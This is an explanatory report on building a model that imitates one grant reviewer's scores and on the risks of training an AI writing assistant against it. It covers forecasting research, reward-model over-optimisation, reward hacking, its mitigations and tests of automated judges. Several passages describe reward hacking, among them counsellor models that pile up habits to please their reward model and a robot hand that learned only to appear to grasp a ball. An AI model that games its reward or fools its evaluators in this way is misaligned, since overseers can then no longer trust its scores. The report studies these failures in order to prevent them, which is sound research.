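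An equal average can beat the better forecaster because some of the two sets of errors cancel out. If neither is biased, the variance of the average's error is

(m² + h² + 2·ρ·m·h) / 4

where m and h are the standard deviations of the model's and the human's errors and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose m is 1 and h is 1.2, so the human is the worse forecaster. If ρ is .3, the average has an error variance of .79, compared with 1 for the model alone. If ρ is .9, the variance is 1.15 and the average is worse than the model.

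A stand-in learns from the expert's scores, so it repeats her systematic mistakes. Its errors will probably be more like hers than the errors of a model fitted to outcomes would be. A funder who averages her score with the stand-in's should therefore expect a smaller gain than Blattberg and Hoch found, mostly from reducing the noise in her scores.

Studies of forecasters who adjust a model's output have more mixed results. *Man vs. Model?* (1990) found that adjustments by prominent macroeconomic forecasters improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies. On average, adjustments helped at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm, perhaps because people make large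 changes when they know something specific and small ones out of habit. In a separate article on the same companies, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) concluded that forecasters adjusted far too much, which fits Meehl's warning.

#### Doctors who know more than the score

A person can be less accurate than a formula and still know something that the formula doesn't include. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such knowledge and applies it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score based on nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, can also be used to make this decision.

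By simple accuracy, the doctors looked worse than the formula. A decision counted as right if the doctor admitted a patient who went on to need urgent treatment, die or return to hospital, or sent home a patient who had none of these outcomes. The doctors admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a risk score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would also have admitted 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%.

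The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine facts and swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors know nothing beyond the nine facts, swapping should remove errors about as often as it adds them. In 1,000 identical pairs, swapping added errors in 42 and removed them in only two. It made no difference in the other pairs because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The doctors could therefore tell apart patients who were identical on the nine facts the formula uses.

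The doctors may have learned some of what they knew by asking patients. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the risk score ignores them, and a patient's record may not mention them. The study doesn't show which facts the doctors used, and a model with access to the full medical record might have some of them. The study also assumes that the doctors' decisions didn't affect the outcomes, which is not entirely safe when one of the outcomes is treatment in hospital.

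A funder that knew how the projects turned out could run the same test on pairs of proposals with the same stand-in score. If the proposals the expert rated higher did better, she knows something useful that the stand-in's score leaves out. A follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), looks for groups of cases that an algorithm can't tell apart but people can. It finds that human judgment can improve predictions for some of these groups, even when the algorithm is better on average, and that those groups can be identified in advance.

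#### Judges who beat a model of themselves

Bail judges decide which defendants to release before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so the judge's leniency did not affect the comparison.

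Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than random choice. On average, the overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again.

Angelova and colleagues also built a model that predicted the judges' own release decisions from the information the algorithm had, which is another case of judgmental bootstrapping. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of their decisions, while the skilled judges did better than theirs. Both groups used the recorded information in much the same way, which suggests that they differed in how they used everything else. A stand-in would have improved on the less skilled judges by removing noise from their decisions, but it would have lost the knowledge that made the skilled judges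 better than their model.

In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. That case gave them almost no information about the next defendant, so it was not a good reason to override a model's prediction.

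The two groups had similar years of experience, so a funder can't tell from an expert's CV whether she is a skilled judge. The clearest difference was that fewer of the skilled judges had worked in law enforcement.

### Asking only for what the model lacks

An expert who reviews a model's prediction can easily add more noise than information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong report in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Suppose the stand-in gives two proposals a 4 and the expert would give each a 2. She knows that the collaborator on the first has left, but she knows nothing special about the second. If she always splits the difference, both get a 3, which is too high for the first and may make a good prediction worse for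 the second.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, suggest asking people how far the algorithm's forecast should move to account for information it doesn't use, instead of asking them for a full forecast. They prove that this leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. A full forecast includes the person's random errors in weighing information the algorithm already uses, whereas someone asked only for an adjustment can answer zero if they have nothing to add.

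If the same kind of fact keeps coming up, the funder can add it to the stand-in's input, for example through a field on the application form for changes in the project team. Grove and Meehl recommend improving a formula with the data that clinicians say they used in cases where they beat it. They also point out that a formula can include a clinician's own rating. Adding fields works for facts that someone thinks to record, but a form can't have a field for every rare fact that could change a judgment.

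### What a score never contained

Even a stand-in that perfectly predicted every score would replace only part of what the expert does.

An expert can ask for missing information before she judges a case. An emergency doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, and a grant reviewer can ask whether the applicant's laboratory already has the equipment. A record of her scores includes the score she gave after hearing the answer, but not the question she asked. A model trained on that record learns to score whatever it receives, even when something important is missing. Developers can build a language model that asks questions, but they would need examples of hers to teach it which gaps she considers serious. The inability to ask matters most when a judgment depends on outside knowledge, such as the size of a market.

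An expert can object to the question she is asked. A scale from 1 to 5 has no number for "this belongs in a different programme" or "our criteria penalise exactly the kind of work we asked for". She can refuse to score a proposal and explain why, but the funder may then record no score, so her most useful response never reaches the training data. In the bail study, the algorithm recommended release or detention, but the skilled judges were much more likely to release defendants on conditions such as counselling or treatment for substance abuse. A model that predicts only whether they released someone would miss those conditions.

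**Explaining a verdict.** IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters?* argues that experts are valuable not only for their accuracy but also for explanations that other people can use. An engineer who wants a building to survive an earthquake needs a geologist to explain what to design for, not just to forecast that an earthquake is likely. Similarly, a rejected applicant can do more with "your control group is too small" than with a score of 2.

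A language model can write such comments too, but the experiments on annotators' explanations showed that sounding like the expert is a different skill from deciding like her. The expert's own explanation can be wrong too. Grove and Meehl answer a similar objection, that clinicians want to change behaviour and not just predict it, by noting that every choice of treatment relies on a prediction about its effect. An expert who writes "A larger control group would fix this" is also predicting the effect of a change.

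The economist Alex Albright studied bail cases in which judges made some decisions with an algorithm's recommendation and others without one. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with the idea that judges bear less of the blame for mistakes when they have a recommendation. A stand-in's score could likewise make a grant panel more willing to fund a risky proposal, even when the score adds no new information.

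Someone also has to respond when an applicant appeals. The expert can defend her score, or admit that she misread the budget and change the score, and her reputation suffers if she handles the appeal badly. A model has no reputation to protect, so the people who chose to use it have to answer for its scores. If none of them has read the proposal, they can explain how the model works but can't judge whether this applicant deserved a 2.

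## Training an AI system against the stand-in

Until now, the stand-in has scored proposals whose authors weren't trying to score well on it. Suppose the funder also uses it to train a writing assistant for applicants. The assistant drafts proposals, the stand-in scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write drafts like the high-scoring ones. Predicting the expert's scores is harder for these drafts than for ordinary proposals, because training rewards whatever the stand-in overrates and the assistant then produces more of it.

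### Why training finds the errors

The effect already appears in best-of-n selection, where the assistant writes n drafts and the stand-in picks the one it scores highest. Suppose the expert's scores for the assistant's drafts would average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the stand-in's scores equal hers plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two sets of scores then have a correlation of .80. The table shows the winning draft's average scores.

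| Drafts to choose from | Stand-in's score | Expert's score | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 3.49 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 4.25 | 3.80 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.62 | 4.04 | 0.58 |

The errors average zero over all drafts, but a draft with a large upward error is more likely to win. Only 64% of the apparent gain is real, because the expert's judgment accounts for that share of the variance in the stand-in's scores (.16 / .25). Shrinking the scores towards the average would correct the winning draft's score from 4.25 to 3.80, but the same draft would still win.

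Random errors make the gain smaller than it looks, but errors that follow a pattern can turn it into a loss. If the longer proposals among the expert's 200 tended to be better, the stand-in may have learned that longer is always better. The assistant will then write longer and longer drafts, past the point where she would lose patience. Her past scores can't correct this, because she never received a proposal that long.

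An ordinary test can easily miss such an error. Suppose the stand-in gives a 5 to any draft with a particular flaw, and one draft in 1,000 has it. A test on 200 drafts has an 82% chance of including no drafts with the flaw, but a set of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself, so it could put the flaw in every draft.

### The over-optimisation curves

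In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far this process can go before it does harm. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model, the "gold model", as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled, then optimised language models against these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

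They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the system's probabilities for its answers haven't changed and grows as they move away from where they started. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score followed two curves:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the curve gives these gains, in standard deviations of the gold score:

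| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/2β = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers, and its height is α²/4β = 1.0. Choosing among more makes the result worse.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain there is βd. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.5 and the gain is 0.90. By d = 8 the gain has fallen to 0.67, and at d = 12.2 the system is no better than before training. These constants are illustrative, and the formula can't be right very close to d = 0 because its slope is infinite there.

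The reward model's score keeps rising after the peak, so the funder needs new scores from the expert to find the peak. If her scores have a standard deviation of 1 and she scores 100 drafts from each of two versions of the assistant, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.28, so a small decline would be hard to detect.

A riddle from the experiments illustrates this: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, its top answer was a muddled description of a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. Among 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, which the gold model also scored higher than the sponge. The curves are averages over many questions, so results for a single question can differ, and the gold model is itself an imperfect judge.

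Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They also warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

The amount of data required is discouraging for a funder with one expert. In these experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. Methods that use features learned from other people's judgments should need fewer comparisons, but the experiments didn't test them.

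### What later work has changed

Some newer methods train a system directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model to exploit, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods.

Gao and colleagues never found a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

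√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If M is the limit, going from 200 comparisons to 2,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 20%. For best-of-n selection, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of drafts worth choosing from grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain when labels were noiseless, and about 95% or 96% when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training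 a system.

Over-optimisation also remains a problem with recent models and real experts' preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as a counsellor. The reward model had learned from the pooled preferences of clinical psychologists. The score it gave the counsellor rose throughout training, but the counsellor's score on a separate benchmark of mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. The share of replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. In a second experiment, on creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

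### Accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour

A funder choosing between several stand-ins might pick the one that best predicts the expert's choices. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works for personal reward models. It used reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model's score influences the language model's choice of each next word, instead of retraining the language model for each user.

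The researchers first checked whether the combined score used during writing ranked the user's preferred text above the rejected one. Across methods, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a reward model's accuracy and the accuracy of the combined score was only .08 to .31 for summaries of Reddit posts. One method predicted 78% of users' choices, but its combined score ranked only 53% of pairs correctly. The language model alone ranked 62% to 65% correctly.

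The researchers also had models write titles for research abstracts and measured how many words each title shared with the one the user had chosen. The table shows some results for the largest writing model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| What guided the writing | Reward model's accuracy | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
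| Personal reward model (LoRE) | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Personal reward model (LoRE-Alt) | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| A few of the user's past titles in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| The user's most relevant past titles in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A gap of 19 percentage points in reward model accuracy made no difference to the titles, and one of the most accurate reward models produced some of the worst titles, although its results varied widely between runs. A reward model's own scores can't show that its influence was beneficial. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, yet the overlap had risen by only half a point.

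Putting examples in the prompt worked better than every reward model when the writing model had at least 3 billion parameters. With smaller writing models, the best reward models did slightly better than examples. A funder could therefore start by giving the writing assistant a few proposals the expert rated highly, without using a reward model.

These results are less conclusive for reinforcement learning. Reward-guided decoding requires scoring unfinished texts, which most reward models weren't trained to do. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since a researcher might have been just as happy with a differently worded title.

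### Going back to the expert during training

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested a more direct remedy: stop training when the expert's scores begin to fall, collect new feedback and update the stand-in. In the two tasks tested, Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal. Each stand-in was built from the same model it was used to train.

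The expert was itself a language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each text, then scored it from 0 to 100. Ye and Benton could therefore train the writers directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 of them, which would be impractical with a person. This training raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton call these increases the performance gap and report how much of it each cheaper method recovers.

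With a prompted stand-in, the loop works like this:

1. The writer produces new texts, and the expert critiques and scores some of them.
2. The expert model turns ten of its critiques into a grading rubric for the stand-in, or the researchers put five critiques straight into the stand-in's prompt. They try 10 or 20 versions and average the scores from the three that agree best with the expert.
3. The writer trains against the stand-in for 50 steps.
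4. The expert scores 100 new texts. If the scores haven't clearly fallen, step 3 repeats. Otherwise, the loop starts again with fresh feedback.

With a fine-tuned stand-in, the researchers instead collected new critiques and retrained the stand-in at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps.

| Stand-in | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given the expert's instructions | 8% of the gap | 39% |
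| Prompted with the expert's feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on less feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Prompting helped with the stories but not with the plans, where the untrained stand-in did slightly better. Haiku may already have judged plans much as Opus did, which would leave a rubric little to add. Rubrics worked better than a fixed set of example critiques. Choosing texts on which the stand-in was unsure, or disagreed most with the expert, was no better than choosing at random.

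Training with "fewer" samples still takes thousands of them. Even the lightest fine-tuning started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round. If a person took 5 to 15 minutes over each critique, the first 3,000 would take 250 to 750 hours. The prompted story-writing run also used about 3,000, mostly to choose between prompts and to check for over-optimisation. For stories, fine-tuning on too few critiques made the stand-in agree with the expert less than it did without any training.

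#### Scores alone and written feedback

Ye and Benton also trained a stand-in for the story expert on the scores alone, using as many graded stories as in the largest fine-tuning run. Over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round. The stand-ins trained on written critiques lasted much longer, and those trained without the scores did as well as those trained with them.

A likely reason is that a score doesn't show what it was given for. If a story gets 80 points, the cause might be its dialogue, its ending or its length, and a model that relies on the wrong feature can still predict the scores of ordinary stories fairly well. Training then pushes the AI writer towards that feature. A critique that praises the dialogue and criticises the length rules out some of these mistakes.

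But the stand-ins trained on critiques also wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, while the one trained on scores gave a number directly. Some of the advantage may therefore come from reasoning about each story, which would help even if the expert had supplied only scores.

A model can also learn to exploit a reward based on written feedback. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that earned credit during training for covering the points in human critiques. It learned to produce far too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark results. With a stricter measure of similarity, it eventually repeated the same critique over and over.

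#### Why re-alignment stayed incomplete

Updating the prompted stand-ins didn't fully restore their agreement with the expert. After 350 steps of story training, new rubrics and examples generally produced lower agreement than the first ones had at the start. Ye and Benton suggest that prompts become less able to correct the stand-in's judgment as optimisation goes on. The stand-in was also giving nearly all the stories close to the maximum score, so its scores barely distinguished between them.

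The correlation between the stand-in's scores and the expert's would fall somewhat even if the stand-in's judgment hadn't got worse. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 0.4 for the expert's scores and 0.3 for the stand-in's errors, which gave a correlation of .80. Training removes the drafts that both would score low. If this halves the spread of the expert's scores to 0.2 and leaves the errors unchanged, the correlation drops to .55. The expert's scores for the remaining drafts are closer together, so errors of the same size make the stand-in put a larger share of pairs in the wrong order.

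#### What changes with a human expert

A human expert would probably be harder to model than Opus. Opus can write thousands of critiques without getting tired, and its repeated scores for the same story typically varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100. The stand-in and the expert were both language models, so they may have shared tastes that a person wouldn't have. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

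Even with the expert's own scores as the target, the writer's outputs became alike as training continued, and the researchers had to decide when to stop. Training on human feedback can fail in a similar way. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on such feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. So even a perfect stand-in for the expert would reward any draft that could fool her.

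### How much more rounds of feedback help

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain should increase by β·d·log k. In the reinforcement-learning example above, four rounds would raise the gain from 0.90 to 2.14. The estimate assumes every round works as well as the first.

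The assumption is too optimistic, according to experiments by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used small models and a larger reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Two choices made the process more reliable:

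- **Keeping all the feedback.** Reward models trained on the labels from every round did better than those trained only on the latest ones.
- **Restarting the system.** Training the original system again with the updated reward model was the safest approach. A system that had already over-optimised was hard to repair.

Ye and Benton's results support restarting. A new story writer trained from the beginning against the second- or third-round stand-in recovered the whole performance gap. One trained against the first-round stand-in, which had learned only from the untrained writer's stories, did not.

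New feedback can also fail to correct an error. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show mathematically how a system's outputs influence what the next reward model learns, and how retraining on outputs that exploit an error can reinforce that error. In their small-scale experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They propose a penalty on outputs that would push the next reward model in the wrong direction, and report that it prevented the problem in a 1-billion-parameter language model.

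A related problem arises if the expert only compares pairs of drafts. Once every draft opens with the same empty phrase, her choices provide no evidence of what she thinks of it. Including older drafts without the phrase in the comparisons would solve this.

Baldo and colleagues tried to fix their counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the worse reply showed one of the habits the model had been rewarding. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed (78.5% to 78.6%). When they trained a counsellor against the revised model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, this time mostly because of different habits.

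### Other defences

Developers often limit how far the system moves from its original version by subtracting from the stand-in's score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two versions. In Gao's experiments, this worked no better than stopping early, because the true score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards solutions where small changes to the system's weights make little difference, since reward models tend to be more accurate there. This performed better than a KL penalty in several experiments with language models.

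**Using several reward models.** If the reward models in an ensemble disagree about a draft, at least one must be wrong. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three reward models give one draft 4.6, 4.5 and 4.4, and a second draft 5.0, 5.0 and 3.8. The second has the higher average (4.6 against 4.5), but the first scores higher under the other two, more cautious rules, unless the variance multiple is small.

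An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error, partly because all the members started from the same language model. Several stand-ins for one expert would usually also be trained on the same few labels from her. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, although ensembles improved when the reward models were larger.

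**Subtracting uncertainty.** A developer can also have a single reward model estimate its uncertainty and lower its score accordingly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes that this approach has strong mathematical guarantees, but that the usual way of computing the uncertainty offers little practical guidance for modern language models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* argues for reward models that predict a distribution of scores, as the judge of philosophical critiques does.

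With one expert, such a distribution mixes uncertainty from a lack of similar proposals in the training data with uncertainty from day-to-day variation in the expert's scores. Only the lack of similar proposals is a reason for caution. A penalty that doesn't separate the two would steer the assistant away from proposals the expert finds borderline, even when the stand-in predicts her average score for them perfectly.

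Baldo and colleagues added new penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model, GLM 5.2, read a sample of the counsellor's replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and described each one in a short rule. A smaller model then checked every reply against the rules, and each violation lowered the reward by half a point. The counsellor's benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, compared with 3.69 and 3.37 without the penalties.

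GLM 5.2 also judged the benchmark, so part of the improvement may reflect how that model scores. With Kimi K3 as a second judge, the score without penalties also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54. The method can only catch habits that have already appeared, and the penalties tended to make habits rarer rather than remove them.

A stand-in for one expert adds another risk, because a language model may flag a habit as bad when the expert likes it. If she values blunt criticism of earlier work, a rule against harsh language would remove a preference the stand-in had learned correctly. The funder could ask her to approve each rule before it takes effect. The counselling run produced only 20 rules, so this would take her far less time than scoring another hundred drafts.

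## Deciding when to trust the stand-in and when to ask the expert

The expert's time is limited, so a funder has to decide which of her judgments a stand-in can replace and which it still needs from her. Four methods can help, but they answer different questions:

| Method | Question it answers | What a good result allows |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test | Does the model match a group of judges about as well as one of its members does? | Using the model instead of recruiting another member |
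| Testing the standard, then the judge | Can experts apply a written standard consistently, and does the model reproduce their decisions? | Applying that standard automatically |
| Prediction-powered inference | How far off is the stand-in on average? | Reporting a corrected average |
| Deferral | Is the stand-in too likely to be wrong about this case? | Letting the stand-in decide the other cases |

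### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who label data often want to know whether a language model can do the work of another human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the model or the left-out annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
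3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model.
4. The model beats this annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

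The allowance, ε, exists because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of .2 for experts, .15 for trained workers and .1 for crowd workers. If an expert does at least as well as the model on 85% of items and the model does at least as well as the expert on 70%, the gap is .15, which is within the allowance for experts. The test must still include enough items to show that the gap is reliably below .2.

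The researchers tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on features related to colour but did poorly on those related to shape, such as asymmetry.

#### Why disagreement can make the test easier

Suppose three reviewers vote on whether to fund each proposal, and each independently decides correctly with the same probability. We test a model that decides by tossing a coin. The last column shows how far the model's share in step 3 falls below a reviewer's.

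| Each reviewer is right | Two reviewers agree | The coin's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 82% of the time | .32 |
| 80% | 68% | .18 |
| 70% | 58% | .08 |
| 60% | 52% | .02 |

With an ε of .2, the coin is within the allowance in every row but the first. If the reviewers are right 70% of the time, the coin would usually pass with 200 proposals, but with an ε of .1 it would need thousands. Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller ε when agreement among annotators is low, and they ask users to report that agreement with the result.

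They also warn that high disagreement makes a model less likely to pass. This warning and the table can both be correct, despite the apparent contradiction, because noise in the remaining annotators' labels pulls the measured gap towards zero, whether the model is better or worse. A good model then needs more items to pass because its measured lead is smaller. A bad model's measured deficit also shrinks, and a generous ε turns a small deficit into a pass.

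*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test from some of the same researchers, has a similar weakness. It replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether disagreement among the labels rises by more than 10%. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when the humans' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was above .1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below .05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least .2.

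When people do agree, the newer test seems to work well. One of its 20 datasets contained images with known correct labels. In 44 of 45 comparisons on that dataset, the test correctly passed a model that was at least as accurate as the average person or failed one that was less accurate. Across all the datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. However, no test that relies on human labels can detect a mistake that the humans and the model share.

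A model can also pass undeservedly when most items have the same score. In one dataset, experts rated summaries for consistency, and the majority score was 5 for 89% of them. Mistral, one of the weaker models, passed on consistency because it also gave mostly 5s. A model that always answered 5 would have passed too. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare scores.

#### What the test means for one expert

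The original test rewards agreement with the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's label. A perfect stand-in for an expert who often dissents would therefore lose points on every item where that expert disagrees with the majority.

Omar and colleagues simulated this problem with two groups of annotators who had different standards. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer errors than the people it imitated. They also tested models on conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when compared with everyone, but only one passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race.

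Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for a single expert, which treats the expert's labels as the truth and tests whether the model comes closer to them than other people do. For example, a funder could ask three less experienced reviewers to score proposals that the expert has already scored. If the model matches her scores better than they do, it is a better substitute for her than they are.

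This version of the test is the most useful for a funder that would otherwise give the expert's proposals to other reviewers. Passing it doesn't show that the stand-in is close enough to the expert to replace her, and the test is easier to pass when those reviewers are weaker. The funder should therefore compare the stand-in with the people who would actually take over her work.

### Testing the standard before the judge

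Goldfarb and colleagues use two tests for the judges of AI-written news answers described earlier. First, two experts who didn't help write the standards label the same items separately, and their alpha should be at least .67. Then the researchers compare the automated judge's labels for the items with the final expert labels, aiming for an F1 score above .70. F1 is high only if the judge finds most items in a category and rarely puts other items in it.

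| What the judge decides | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | .83 | .81 |
| Whether a source is state-controlled | .69 | .97 |
| Whether an answer is neutral | .72 | .86 |
| Which way an answer leans politically | .65 | .79 |

Political lean narrowly failed the first test but passed the second. This is possible because a senior expert settled the disagreements before anyone compared the judge with the labels. The judge can learn to reproduce those decisions even if two qualified people applying the same standard would often disagree, so its F1 is weak evidence of whether the standard is clear.

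A fixed F1 target can also be too easy to meet. If 80% of answers are neutral, a judge that labels every answer neutral gets an F1 of .71 when categories are weighted by size, as they are in the table. The news judges also scored .73 to .95 when every category counted equally, so the weighting doesn't explain their results.

A model can match experts on parts of a judgment and still differ from them on the whole. The judge ranked individual sources much as the experts did, with a correlation of .76, but its scores for the sourcing of whole answers correlated only .37 with theirs. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own rubrics without expert guidance did worse on whole answers, with correlations of .14 and .16.

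For a stand-in for one expert, the funder should first test how consistent her own judgments are, rather than how much experts agree with each other. Low agreement between experts may come from lasting differences in judgment rather than an unclear standard. If she agrees with herself much more than with her colleagues, the case for a personal stand-in is strong, even though the panel would fail a test of agreement between experts.

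### Correcting an average with a few expert scores

Sometimes a funder needs only an average, for example to compare the proposals in two programmes. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the stand-in's scores for all the items with the expert's scores for a random sample:

corrected average = stand-in's average + average of (expert's score − stand-in's score) in the sample

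Suppose the stand-in gives 1,000 proposals an average of 3.8. The expert scores 50 of them, and her scores are 0.3 lower on average than the stand-in's for the same proposals. The corrected average is 3.5. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, is

√(variance of the stand-in's scores / 1,000 + variance of the gaps / 50)

If the standard deviation is 1.0 for the stand-in's scores and 0.6 for the gaps, the standard error is √(.001 + .0072) = .09. The expert's 50 scores alone, with a standard deviation of 1.1, would give a standard error of .16. She would have to score about 150 proposals to reach .09 without the stand-in.

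This saving requires a very good stand-in. The three standard deviations imply that its scores correlate .84 with hers, which is the highest correlation a perfect stand-in could reach if 30% of the variance in her scores were noise. If the correlation were only .50, the standard error would be .15, and the stand-in would contribute almost nothing. A poor stand-in makes the corrected average less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that the funder chooses the sample at random and keeps those proposals out of the stand-in's training data.

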